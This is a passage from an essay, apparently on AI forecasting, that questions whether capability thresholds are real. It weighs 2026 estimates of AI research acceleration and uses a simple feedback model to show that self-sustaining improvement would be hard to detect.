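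The best defence of levels is that some thresholds might be real, whatever scale people use. Automating AI research is the usual candidate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold of doubled progress. But doubling is itself a conventional threshold, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of METR's estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so progress may not have doubled. The size of the acceleration also depends on what people measure. Cotra calculates that for overall progress to double, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast, because computing power contributes the rest. Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms, so it must be four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times once the easy ideas have gone.

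A more natural dividing line is the point at which improvement sustains itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether more capable AI produces enough extra research to keep progress accelerating without more computing power. If each unit of progress always leads to 0.9 further units in the next round, the total from one initial unit stays below 10, but at 1.1 further units it grows without limit. Davidson thinks METR's findings make the second case somewhat more likely, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still prevent it. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

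If this threshold exists, it would be very hard to see. After three rounds the totals are 2.7 and 3.3 units, a difference that could easily fall within the margins of error described above. After 50 rounds they are about 10 and 1,164. Neither a level nor an index would jump when the threshold is crossed, so detecting the crossing would require estimating *r*.
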